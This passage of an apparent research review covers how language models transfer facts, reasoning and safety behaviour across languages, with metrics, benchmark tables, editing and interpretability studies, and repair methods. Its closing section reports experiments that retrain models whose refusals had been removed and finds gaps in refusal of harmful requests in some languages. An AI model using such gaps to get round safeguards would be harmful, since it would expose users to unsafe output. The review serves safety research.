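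Subtracting a model's accuracy in other languages from its accuracy in English can also mislead. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder multiple-choice exam in 29 languages, the gap between English and the other languages was 2.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and 6.4 points for the 27-billion version. The larger model looks worse only because the smaller one got so few answers right in English that its accuracy had little room to fall in other languages.

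The usual transfer score is the share of correct source-language answers that are also correct in the target language. This score is also flawed, because it can understate transfer when each question is asked only once. Suppose a model gets three questions right 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in both languages, so its transfer is perfect. On average, it will get 1.5 right in the source language and, if the attempts are independent, 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.93 right in both. Its transfer score is therefore only 0.93 / 1.5, or 62%.

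In general, let *s* be the share of attempts at a question that are right in the source language, and *p(s)* how common each value of *s* is. With perfect transfer, the expected share in the target language is also *s*, and the transfer score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(s)\, s \cdot s\, ds}{\int_0^1 p(s)\, s\, ds}$$

If every value of *s* from 0 to 1 is equally common, the score is (1/3) / (1/2), or two thirds. If the model nearly always answers correctly in the source language, the score approaches 1. A model's transfer score can therefore rise just because the model becomes more reliable in the source language.

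### The hardness-adjusted transfer score

Bajpai and colleagues' alternative compares models as if their questions were spread evenly from very hard to very easy in the source language. With *T* as the share of attempts that are right in the target language, the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score is

$$\text{HAT} = 2\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s]\, ds$$

The researchers ask each question ten times in each language, plot the two success rates against each other and fit a straight line through the origin. The score is the slope of that line, so perfect transfer gives a score of 1. A score of 0.8 means that if the model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts in the source language, it will, on average, answer it correctly in 40% of its attempts in another language.

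The table compares the measures on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Accuracy in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 29.4% | 44.9% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5% | 66.0% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.8% | 58.8% | 0.64 |
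| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 32.1% | 0.48 |

The HAT scores of the two GPT-OSS models differ by less than the margin of error, despite a sixfold difference in size. Gemini 3 Flash has much more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Flash but is barely better at transferring it across languages. Reasoning before answering matters much more, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's score falls from 0.82 to 0.60 without it. The Gemini models' reasoning is almost entirely in English whatever the language of the question, and on ECLeKTic it is 14% to 19% longer when the question is in a language other than the source language.

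The HAT score doesn't correct for guessing. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a model that picked at random from ten options on every attempt would score about 0.53. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.58, so its result is poor support for the study's conclusion that transfer works even in very small models. The score also doesn't show how a model came to know a fact in the target language, so a model that had learned every fact separately in both languages could score 1.

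### Reasoning transfers better than facts

The other two tests depend less on obscure facts. MGSMv2 is a corrected translation of 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, and each problem contains all the information needed to solve it. MMLU-ProX-Lite requires reasoning and academic knowledge, most of which is widely documented.

To measure progress, the researchers looked for a group of newer models whose results fell on a different line from the rest. They found such a group on the mathematics test, where its median score was 0.97 against 0.90 for the other models, and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, where it was 0.93 against 0.75. They found no such group on ECLeKTic and described progress there as stalled.

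This method exaggerates the contrast, because it picks the newer models that best fit a separate line. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, for example, it grouped Claude Opus 4.7 with the older models. The study also reports a plain split by the date at which each model's knowledge ends:

| Test | Before January 2025 | January 2025 or later | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSMv2 (mathematics) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
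| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| ECLeKTic (facts) | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

By this split, ECLeKTic improved by ten points, more than mathematics did. But all eight older models are open-weight, while the newer group includes Gemini and Claude, so some of each gain may reflect the kind of model rather than how new it is.

The last two columns, which average over all 20 models, show a clearer difference. Sharing a script with the source language has a large effect on ECLeKTic and almost none on the other tests. A model can apply a general method to the numbers in a Hindi mathematics problem, but to answer an ECLeKTic question it has to connect a name in one script with a fact it learned in another.

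*INCLUDE-2.0* allows a similar comparison within a single test, because it has exam questions in their original language and in English translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 75.2% of questions about local knowledge correctly in the original language but only 63.3% in English, a loss of 11.9 points. It also lost 5.6 points on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the region makes no difference, so flaws in the translations may explain nearly half of the first loss. Even in 2026, changing the language lowered accuracy on local knowledge about six points more than on these subjects for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and between five and eight points more for each of the four frontier models.

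### Facts that models store but can't recall

A third study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), separates facts a model has stored from facts it can use, but does not compare languages. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club.

They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original article up to the point where the answer appears, can complete the sentence or answer a question about it without thinking first. They count a fact as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the article. Two are in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two are in reverse (who first played at the Boardwalk?). In each case, more than half of eight answers must be correct.

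GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of all the facts without thinking. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test independently 80% of the time, it would appear to have encoded 96% of facts and to know only 41%. The article may also help a model guess.

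The effect of thinking is more convincing. With thinking, models got right 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. If most of these gains came from lucky guesses, the difference should be smaller.

Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that a model recalls a fact best when the question resembles the text it learned the fact from. A question in another language differs from that text much more than a reversed question does, so recall failures could plausibly explain some of the cross-lingual gap. But the study covers only Wikipedia, and models may have encoded fewer of the local facts that matter most here.

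### Where these findings conflict with the pretraining experiments

Gaber and colleagues planted invented facts in pretraining text and found that training on a fact in Arabic barely helped a model answer in English. Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the claim that knowledge is usually available in every language arises because the two are about different things.

Gaber and colleagues measured how much a model learns from text in another language, while Piratla and colleagues measured whether a finished model can produce the answer. A model could store a fact in a form tied to Hindi and still reach it from a Hebrew question by thinking in English or Hindi first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score falls when it answers without thinking, which suggests that this happens often. If so, developers could close much of the gap in answers after pretraining, as Piratla and colleagues recommend.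 But, as Gaber and colleagues point out, this would not recover the capacity and computing power that the model had used to learn the same fact twice.

Findings conflict on whether scatter explains the gap in models that answer without reasoning first. Gaber and colleagues' test takes the option the model gives the highest probability, so it involves no random sampling of words. If facts read in Arabic were available in English, but with probability spread more evenly across the options, the right option would still usually rank first. But reading a fact in Arabic barely raised accuracy in English, so scatter doesn't explain the gap in these models.

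It may still hold for larger models, but size can't be the whole reason. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.48 on ECLeKTic, while a model with seven times as many parameters transferred only 5.9% of the invented facts in Gaber and colleagues' experiment. The two scores measure different things, but the facts also differ. Many ECLeKTic questions involve two languages with the same script, and some of the facts have probably appeared in other languages, neither of which is true of the invented facts.

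In their Persian experiment with real facts, Oji and colleagues found an intermediate level of transfer, about 17% after correcting for guessing. This suggests that choosing the facts and removing duplicates both matter, and that benchmark scores overstate how much knowledge transfers between languages.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question, researchers could plant invented facts in one language while pretraining a large model on many languages, then give it ordinary instruction tuning. They would ask about each fact a hundred times in another language, with and without thinking. They would also ask about similar invented organisations that appeared nowhere in the training text, to find out where the model's guesses centre. The three explanations predict different results:

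| Explanation | Most common answer without thinking | Most common answer with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is locked in one language | A guess, as for unseen organisations | A guess, as for unseen organisations |
| The fact is available but answers scatter | The right answer | The right answer |
| The model reaches the fact by changing language | A guess, as for unseen organisations | The right answer |

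Different facts may well fit different rows, so the useful result would be the share of facts in each row and how that share changes with the number of exposures and the script. An easier first step, which needs no new training, would be to add invented organisations with Indian names to the year questions in ECLeKTic. If the model's guesses for these also centred near 1992, the pattern that Piratla and colleagues found for Kreeda Bharti would no longer be evidence that the model knew the date.

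## Internal studies and repair experiments on facts

A model's answers alone can't show whether it stores a fact once or separately for each language, so some researchers look inside the model. They alter a stored fact and check which languages' answers change, read the model's intermediate answer at each stage of processing, or search for the components that recall depends on. Others try to repair the gap between languages, and whether a repair works is evidence about the gap's cause.

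### Changing a fact in one language

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues ran a much larger version of Jirui Qi and colleagues' fact-editing experiment in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2025). They took facts that a model knew in one language, replaced them with false but plausible ones, and then asked the model about them in 12 other languages. If the model has a single memory of where Alan Turing was born, editing it in English should change the answer in Hebrew too.

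They made 500 edits per language in each of four models with about seven billion parameters: BLOOM, Qwen, Mistral and LLaMA 2. Their main editing method, MEMIT, adjusts a range of middle layers that earlier research had linked to factual recall. Two other methods gave similar results. For each pair of languages *A* and *B*, they compared two shares:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{facts known in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{facts known in } A}, \qquad \text{sharing} = \frac{\text{edits in } A \text{ whose false answer also appears in } B}{\text{edits that succeed in } A}$$

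Agreement was much higher than sharing, especially between languages with different scripts. For those languages, BLOOM had the highest averages of the four models, with 36% agreement and 8.4% sharing. For languages with the same script, Mistral had the highest averages, with 54.7% agreement and 37.6% sharing.

The two measures sometimes gave opposite results. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more edits with one another than with Latin-script languages, but their correct answers agreed more with the Latin-script languages. Learning the same facts separately in each language would produce this pattern, because the models knew more facts in the Latin-script languages.

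The cost of separate memories was considerable. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. Complete sharing could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. (The paper's abstract gives 150%, which doesn't match these figures.)

An edit made in one language may fail to carry over to another even if both languages use the same stored memory. MEMIT treats a layer as a lookup table, in which the model's internal pattern for a name is the key that retrieves a fact. The Hebrew spelling of "Turing" may produce a slightly different pattern, which could be close enough to retrieve the original memory but not the edited one. Languages may therefore share more stored facts than the editing results suggest.

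### Reading an unfinished answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the model's internal state. Normally the model converts only the last layer's state into a token. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer's state, to show which token would be most likely if the model stopped there.

Wang and colleagues used it on LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters and BLOOM with 560 million. Their 2,619 facts covered subjects such as capitals, continents and religions. At each layer, they recorded how highly the model ranked the right answer, both in the language of the question and in English.

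The study found that LLaMA 2 recalled facts in three stages. Around layer 9, the internal state began to reflect the kind of fact requested, such as a capital. From about layer 12, the correct answer rose in the ranking in both English and the question's language. From layer 28, the English answer dropped and the answer in the question's language overtook it.

In the middle layers, the states for the same question in two languages were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). Questions about the capitals of two different countries also produced similar states at first, but they diverged from about layer 12. The similarity between languages after that point must therefore depend on the answer as well as the type of question. Wang and colleagues describe these middle layers as a concept space largely independent of the input language,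 though in LLaMA 2 it favoured English words.

They then examined questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in another language. On average, the right answer still rose through the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. When the researchers asked LLaMA 2 in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, the English word "Amsterdam" ranked first in the later middle layers, but the model answered "La Haya" (The Hague). For a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, the leading answer changed from Bonn to Berlin in the same way.

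If the last layers cause these errors, skipping them should help. The researchers fitted a linear function that maps a late layer's output directly to the final state, using 25 correctly answered examples of each type of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples gave 72.3% in LLaMA 2 and 31.7% in BLOOM.

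The last layers evidently turn some right answers into wrong ones, but the shortcut removed only about 15% of each model's errors. In LLaMA 2, the shortcut started at layer 30, two layers after the model begins to switch languages, so it may have missed some errors from the start of the switch. Even so, this only weakly supports the idea that the switch causes most of the gap.

### Recognising the name

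A model can also fail at the first step by not connecting the name in the question with the name it knows. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the same 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and separately asked them to translate the names in those facts. The better a model translated names between two languages, the more consistent its answers were across them. For names that were the subject of the question, the correlation was above 0.7 in every model.

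They also report that in the Gemma and Qwen models, over 99% of consistently recalled facts had matched names, meaning that the model could translate at least one of the fact's two names in at least one direction. But the largest Gemma model could do this for nearly every fact, including the 36% that it did not recall correctly in both languages, so matched names are clearly not enough for consistent recall. The rare facts with no matched name are more informative, because the models recalled fewer than 10% of them correctly in both languages, though the model may just be weak in one of the languages.

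Supplying the English name is a better test of cause. The researchers added it in brackets after the original, so a Japanese question about France contained both spellings.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 27% | 31% | 27% | 28% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 43% | 56% | 39% | 55% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51% | 58% | 51% | 60% |
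| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% |

The larger OLMo model, trained mainly on English, gained most. It presumably had more English knowledge that it could not retrieve from a foreign spelling. The larger Gemma model had less to gain, since it already recognised most of the names. Bandarkar and colleagues' models gained much less from the original name, but their questions covered much more obscure subjects.

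Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, also found failures well before the last layers. They used activation patching, which copies the model's internal state from one run into another. They took reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian, and replaced part of the model's state during the Italian run with the state from the English run.

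Copying from the early layers had little effect. At layer 14 of 32, copying the state at the next-to-last token corrected 69% of the 148 wrong answers. The state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter also corrected some answers, so part of the effect came from copying the answer letter. But 41% of the wrong answers changed only when the English question had the same meaning. The Italian runs had therefore often gone wrong by the middle of the model.

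This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Each reading question came with its passage, and the answer was a letter from A to D. The model did not have to recall a fact or produce an Italian word, so the test could not have shown a failure to switch languages at the end.

### Misrouted attention

Some questions require combining two facts. To name the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, a model must connect Faris to the United States and the United States to Washington. Qwen2.5-7B answered this question correctly in English but gave "Toronto" in Italian.

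Sun, Huang and colleagues (*Bridging the Language Gap*, AAAI 2026) traced such errors by estimating how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Neurons are the model's individual computing units, and attention heads move information between positions in the text.

Many of the important neurons were the same in every language. One responded to text about Washington, D.C. in both English and Italian. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But a head that drew on neurons for "America" in the English question drew on neurons for "Canada" in the Italian one. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian. They conclude that the model has the facts but its attention heads fail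 to retrieve them.

The example is weaker support for this than it first appears. Toronto is not the capital of Canada, so the Italian run went wrong at the second step as well as the first. Amplifying "America" also gives the model the result of the first step, which would push the answer towards Washington even if the model had no memory of Faris's citizenship accessible from Italian.

Sun and colleagues tested their diagnosis by training only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. For comparison, they trained the whole model, with ordinary fine-tuning or DPO, and separately the 100 least important heads. The last column of the table is the average over Chinese, Arabic, Polish, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Italian.

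| Training | Japanese | English | Six other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Whole model, fine-tuning | 22.4% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Whole model, DPO | 24.1% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| 100 least important heads | 17.1% | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| 40 most important heads | 20.3% | 27.4% | 16.9% |

Training the 40 heads raised accuracy in every language. But training the least important heads produced an average gain about two thirds as large, which would be surprising if the fault lay in the 40. English also improved more than the six untrained languages, so its lead over them grew from 8.1 to 10.5 points. The training seems to have made the model better at two-step questions in general.

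The comparison with full fine-tuning also makes the method look better than it should. After full fine-tuning, English accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, fell from 74.7% to 6.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, and the drop is weak evidence of how much it had forgotten.

### One concept, two memories

All of these studies suggest that a model uses much of the same machinery in its middle layers to process different languages. They variously place the failure in recognising a name, routing attention or producing the answer in the right language. More than one of these explanations could be right, because a single model could fail in different ways on different questions.

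The harder conflict is between Wang and colleagues, who found a common concept space, and Ifergan and colleagues, who found little sharing of facts across scripts. Both studies tested BLOOM and LLaMA 2 models.

However, a model can represent an answer the same way in two languages while storing the fact separately for each. Suppose a model learns from English text that Bach died in Leipzig, and again from Russian text. Both memories can lead to the same internal pattern for Leipzig. The logit lens would then show the English word "Leipzig" during a Russian question, and the model's internal states would look alike whether the question was in English or Russian. But an edit to the English memory would leave the Russian one intact.

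The same applies to the neuron for Washington, which represents a city involved in many facts. The evidence for shared concepts is therefore good, but the evidence for shared facts is much weaker. It is weakest for the well-known capitals and continents in these tests, because they probably appear in a model's training data in many languages.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Early repairs added cross-lingual examples to instruction tuning. *CrossIn*, for instance, mixed in examples with the instruction in one language and the answer in another, but its gains don't show whether a model taught a new fact in one language could recall it in another.

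Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) trains a model on its own probabilities and needs no correct answers. It comes from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (this is Tianyu Liu; Yihong Liu led the study of names). For each question, the method combines the probabilities that the original model gives to an answer in two languages. Ignoring complications from imperfect translation, the target for language 1 is

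$$\pi^*(y_1 \mid x_1) \propto \rho(y_1 \mid x_1)\,\rho(y_2 \mid x_2)^{\beta_1}$$

Here *ρ* is the original model, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the same question in languages 1 and 2, and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the same answer in those languages. The strength *β*<sub>1</sub> sets how far language 1 follows language 2. The target for language 2 has the same form with its own strength, *β*<sub>2</sub>.

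Suppose a model gives Ottawa 90% and Toronto 10% in English, but Ottawa 40% and Toronto 60% in Chinese. With both strengths at 1, the products are 0.36 and 0.06, which normalize to a target of 86% for Ottawa and 14% for Toronto in both languages. The target favors the answer from the more confident language, which usually helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. But a confident error in Chinese could also override a less confident correct answer in English.

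The method raised consistency in all the models tested, though by varying amounts. When the researchers trained five of the larger models on English and one other language at a time, consistency on factual questions rose by 12 to 17 points and accuracy outside English by 12 to 18 points. When they trained on 12 languages together, using a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-14B gained 9.6 points outside English, but the newer Qwen3-14B gained only 1.3.

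When the researchers applied copying equally strongly in both directions between Swahili and English, Swahili accuracy rose by 2.3 points but English accuracy fell by 4.8 points. When they made Swahili follow English closely and left English nearly fixed, Swahili gained 4.2 points and English did not decline.

After training on just 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B was about 11 points more consistent on other subjects. Its accuracy outside English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 in college mathematics. The model can't have learned anatomy from economics questions, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. It could have gained better access to its English knowledge, or just become better at handling multiple-choice questions in other languages.

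### Five methods on the same facts

Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several repairs on 58,807 facts from the database Wikidata, each written as a four-option question in 12 languages. They used two models with seven billion parameters, the mainly English OLMo 2 and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. The comparison covered five methods:

- Supervised tuning on the right answers in every language.
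- DCO.
- CM-Align, a form of preference tuning that uses the model's English answers as its reference.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question in all 12 languages. It earns a point for each right answer, loses half a point for an answer that is not among the options, and earns an extra point if all 12 are right.
- Continued pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mainly translated TED talks.

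The researchers tested each model on facts that were not in its training. They also used Wang and colleagues' questions without answer options, in seven languages from the training data and ten that were not in it. In the table, the rows marked "untrained" give accuracy as a percentage and consistency as a score out of 100. The other rows give the change in points.

| Model and method | Multiple-choice accuracy, nine well-resourced languages | Consistency | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, unseen languages |
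|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, untrained** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Continued pretraining | −0.2 | +1.3 | −7.5 | −5.0 |
| **Qwen2.5, untrained** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
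| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| Continued pretraining | −5.2 | −1.2 | −8.8 | −12.0 |

No method was best at everything. Supervised tuning gave the largest gains in multiple-choice accuracy but little improvement in free-form answers. DCO gave the largest gains in consistency, but in Qwen2.5 those gains disappeared when the model had no options to choose from. For free-form answers, CM-Align worked best in OLMo 2, probably because English is by far that model's strongest language, and reinforcement learning worked best in Qwen2.5.

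DCO made OLMo 2's answers more consistent across languages, but some of that consistency was in wrong answers. The share of facts that the model got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong answer in all 12 rose from 1.5% to 4.1%.

The free-form gains are also hard to interpret. Before reinforcement learning, much of OLMo 2's output was incoherent, with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer such answers. That improvement is useful, but it partly reflects the model learning how to answer, which may also explain why the gains reached languages absent from the training data.

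Continued pretraining probably did the reverse. In OLMo 2, free-form accuracy fell while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the parallel text disrupted how the model answered without erasing much knowledge. Qwen2.5 got worse on both measures, so it may also have lost some knowledge.

After reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English, and about a third fewer for Bengali and Swahili. The training therefore did not clearly make the model less dependent on English. A larger role for English could still accompany better answers in other languages, but it doesn't look like a move towards storing knowledge in a language-neutral way.

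### Do new facts cross after a repair?

None of these training experiments taught a model a new fact in one language and then tested it in another. DCO's target only combines answers that the model already favours in some language. The PolyFact training questions appeared in all 12 languages, so a model could learn any new fact in them separately in each language. Adding an English name to a question, or skipping the last layers, helps only if the model has already stored the fact.

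Access to facts remained poor in distant languages, even after training. Before training, OLMo 2 answered 75.6% of the PolyFact questions correctly in English but only 25.7% in Arabic, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reinforcement learning on up to 40,000 facts raised the Arabic score to only 26.6%, and supervised tuning raised it to 27.3%. The model may have been too weak in Arabic to understand the questions, in which case better access to the facts it knew in English would not have helped much.

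Ifergan and colleagues came closest to a test with new facts when they inserted false ones. They also edited a version of LLaMA 2 that its developers had trained further on Chinese, and a version of Mistral trained further on Hebrew.

| Model | From English to the added language | From the added language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 with added Chinese | 4% | 2% |
| Mistral with added Hebrew | 6% | 10% |

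These rates were several times higher than in the original models but still very low, even though over 80% of the edits succeeded in the language they were made in. Gao and colleagues also found almost no transfer of invented facts into Chinese in a larger version of the same extended model.

Planted facts have transferred between languages much more readily when researchers changed how the model represented words during pretraining, as with Gaber and colleagues' word-wise translation. A repair after pretraining might still help new facts transfer if it improved the model's general ability to use what it learned in English to answer in other languages. DCO's gains in subjects outside its training data give some reason to try this. Researchers could test it by teaching invented facts in English to a repaired model and an unrepaired copy, then comparing their answers in the other languages.

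## Experiments that train safety behaviour in one language

Safety behaviour may transfer well between languages even though facts transfer poorly. In fully trained models, mathematical reasoning transfers better than obscure facts do, and refusing a request may be more like reasoning than like recalling a fact. To find out, researchers have trained models to behave safely in one or a few languages and tested them in others.

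### Which parts of a refusal depend on facts

In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues separated reasoning from recall. They fine-tuned four models of about seven billion parameters each on English questions and tested them in nine other languages. For one set of questions that needed background facts, they varied how many of those facts the prompt included. In every model and language, performance carried over from English better when the prompt supplied the facts.

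A second set needed no stored facts. Models had to add numbers, rearrange lists of words or draw conclusions from statements about invented things. The transfer score rescales Gao and colleagues' cross-retrieval ratio so that complete transfer scores 100%:

$$\text{XLTR}(s,t) = \frac{\dfrac{|C_s \cap C_t|}{|C_s|} - A_r}{1 - A_r}$$

Here *C<sub>s</sub>* and *C<sub>t</sub>* are the questions the model gets right in the source and target languages, and *A<sub>r</sub>* is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model gets 80 four-option questions right in English and 74 of those in Chinese too. The shared fraction is 92.5%, and the score is (92.5 − 25) / 75, or 90%.

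On the fact-free questions, scores often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. The exceptions were mostly languages that a model handled badly, such as Hebrew and Arabic for LLaMA 2. When Hu and colleagues used models that other developers had trained further in Hebrew, the score rose above 95%.

However, digits look the same in most of these languages, and the models' pretraining data almost certainly included addition. The English fine-tuning may mainly have taught the models to apply an existing skill to a new kind of question, and the same may be true of training them to refuse.

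A refusal can be split similarly into recognising that a request is harmful, deciding to decline it, and sometimes knowing local facts, such as which group a slur refers to. The decision to decline is a general rule, so it should transfer about as well as arithmetic. Recognising harm depends on how well the model reads the language. Local facts should transfer as badly as other facts. This split predicts where transfer should fail, but nobody has shown that models process refusals in these separate steps.

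### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

Early studies of harmful requests suggested that English safety training carried over poorly to other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found that it carried over well when the aim was to reduce how often a model writes insults, threats or obscenities when continuing a text.

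They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language that were designed to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective, an automated scoring tool, rated as toxic.

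| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained all the weights of the two smallest models but under 2% of the weights in the others. Every model's text also became somewhat less fluent.

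To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach examined the neurons in mGPT. Using English data, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words with related meanings in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Suppressing all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had a similar effect. Pretraining had already produced neurons that the languages shared, so training on English examples was enough to reduce their activity in every language.

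Transfer was uneven, and accuracy on bilingual sentence retrieval accounted for about half of the variation between languages, with a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and the reduction in toxicity. For each sentence in, say, Hindi, this test checks whether the English sentence with the closest internal representation in the model is its translation. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. They also had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages, so the correlation can't show whether alignment with English matters in itself or only reflects how well the model knows the language. The scoring tool didn't support low-resource languages, where transfer is most likely to fail.

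Avoiding toxic words is also easier than refusing harmful requests, because a model can stop swearing in Korean without understanding the request. A politely worded request for help with fraud may contain no toxic words.

### Retraining models that had lost their refusals

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusals directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Finished models have usually had some safety training, which makes it hard to see what further training adds. The researchers therefore started with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. These versions gave unsafe responses to 59% and 68% of harmful requests, respectively.

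The researchers built a training dataset called RefusEU in 12 European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. ("Low-resource" is relative here, since Polish and Czech have far more text than most languages.) Each example has a harmful request, a refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language, covering the same 14 categories of harm.

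The researchers trained each model with DPO on four mixtures of languages, using 2,889 examples per language. They tested it on 1,400 new requests per language. Two safety classifiers judged the responses, and GPT-4o-mini settled disagreements. The table gives the average rates of unsafe responses.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
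|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Training the 70B model only in English lowered its unsafe-response rate in low-resource languages by 59.6 points. Training it in all 12 languages lowered the rate by 67.9 points, so English alone achieved about 88% of that reduction. Most of the safe behaviour evidently carried over to languages that the English-only retraining never used.

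The remaining 12% still matters. After English-only training, the 70B model gave unsafe responses to about 9% of harmful requests in these languages, compared with about 0.8% after training on all 12 languages. In English, the rate was 0.05%. The rate was highest in Slovenian, at 19.8%, and was 2.1% in Polish. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that "aligning models exclusively in English is insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety". That is right for the 70B model if the aim is to make it as safe in other languages as it is in English.

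The comparison also changes the amount of training, because the 12-language mixture has 12 times as many examples as the English one and the researchers trained on each mixture for three epochs. The extra data can't easily explain the whole effect, though. Going from English to all six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six but left the rate in low-resource languages at 5.2%. Adding the low-resource languages only doubled the data, and the rate fell to 0.8%. A mixture with about 240 examples in each language would have matched the English set in size and shown how much the extra data contributed.

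*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives some further support for including weaker languages. Training only on high-resource languages consistently did worse than a method that also used others. After the high-resource-only training, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses 23.4% of the time on MultiJail, a test of harmful requests in ten languages.

### When English-only training looks better

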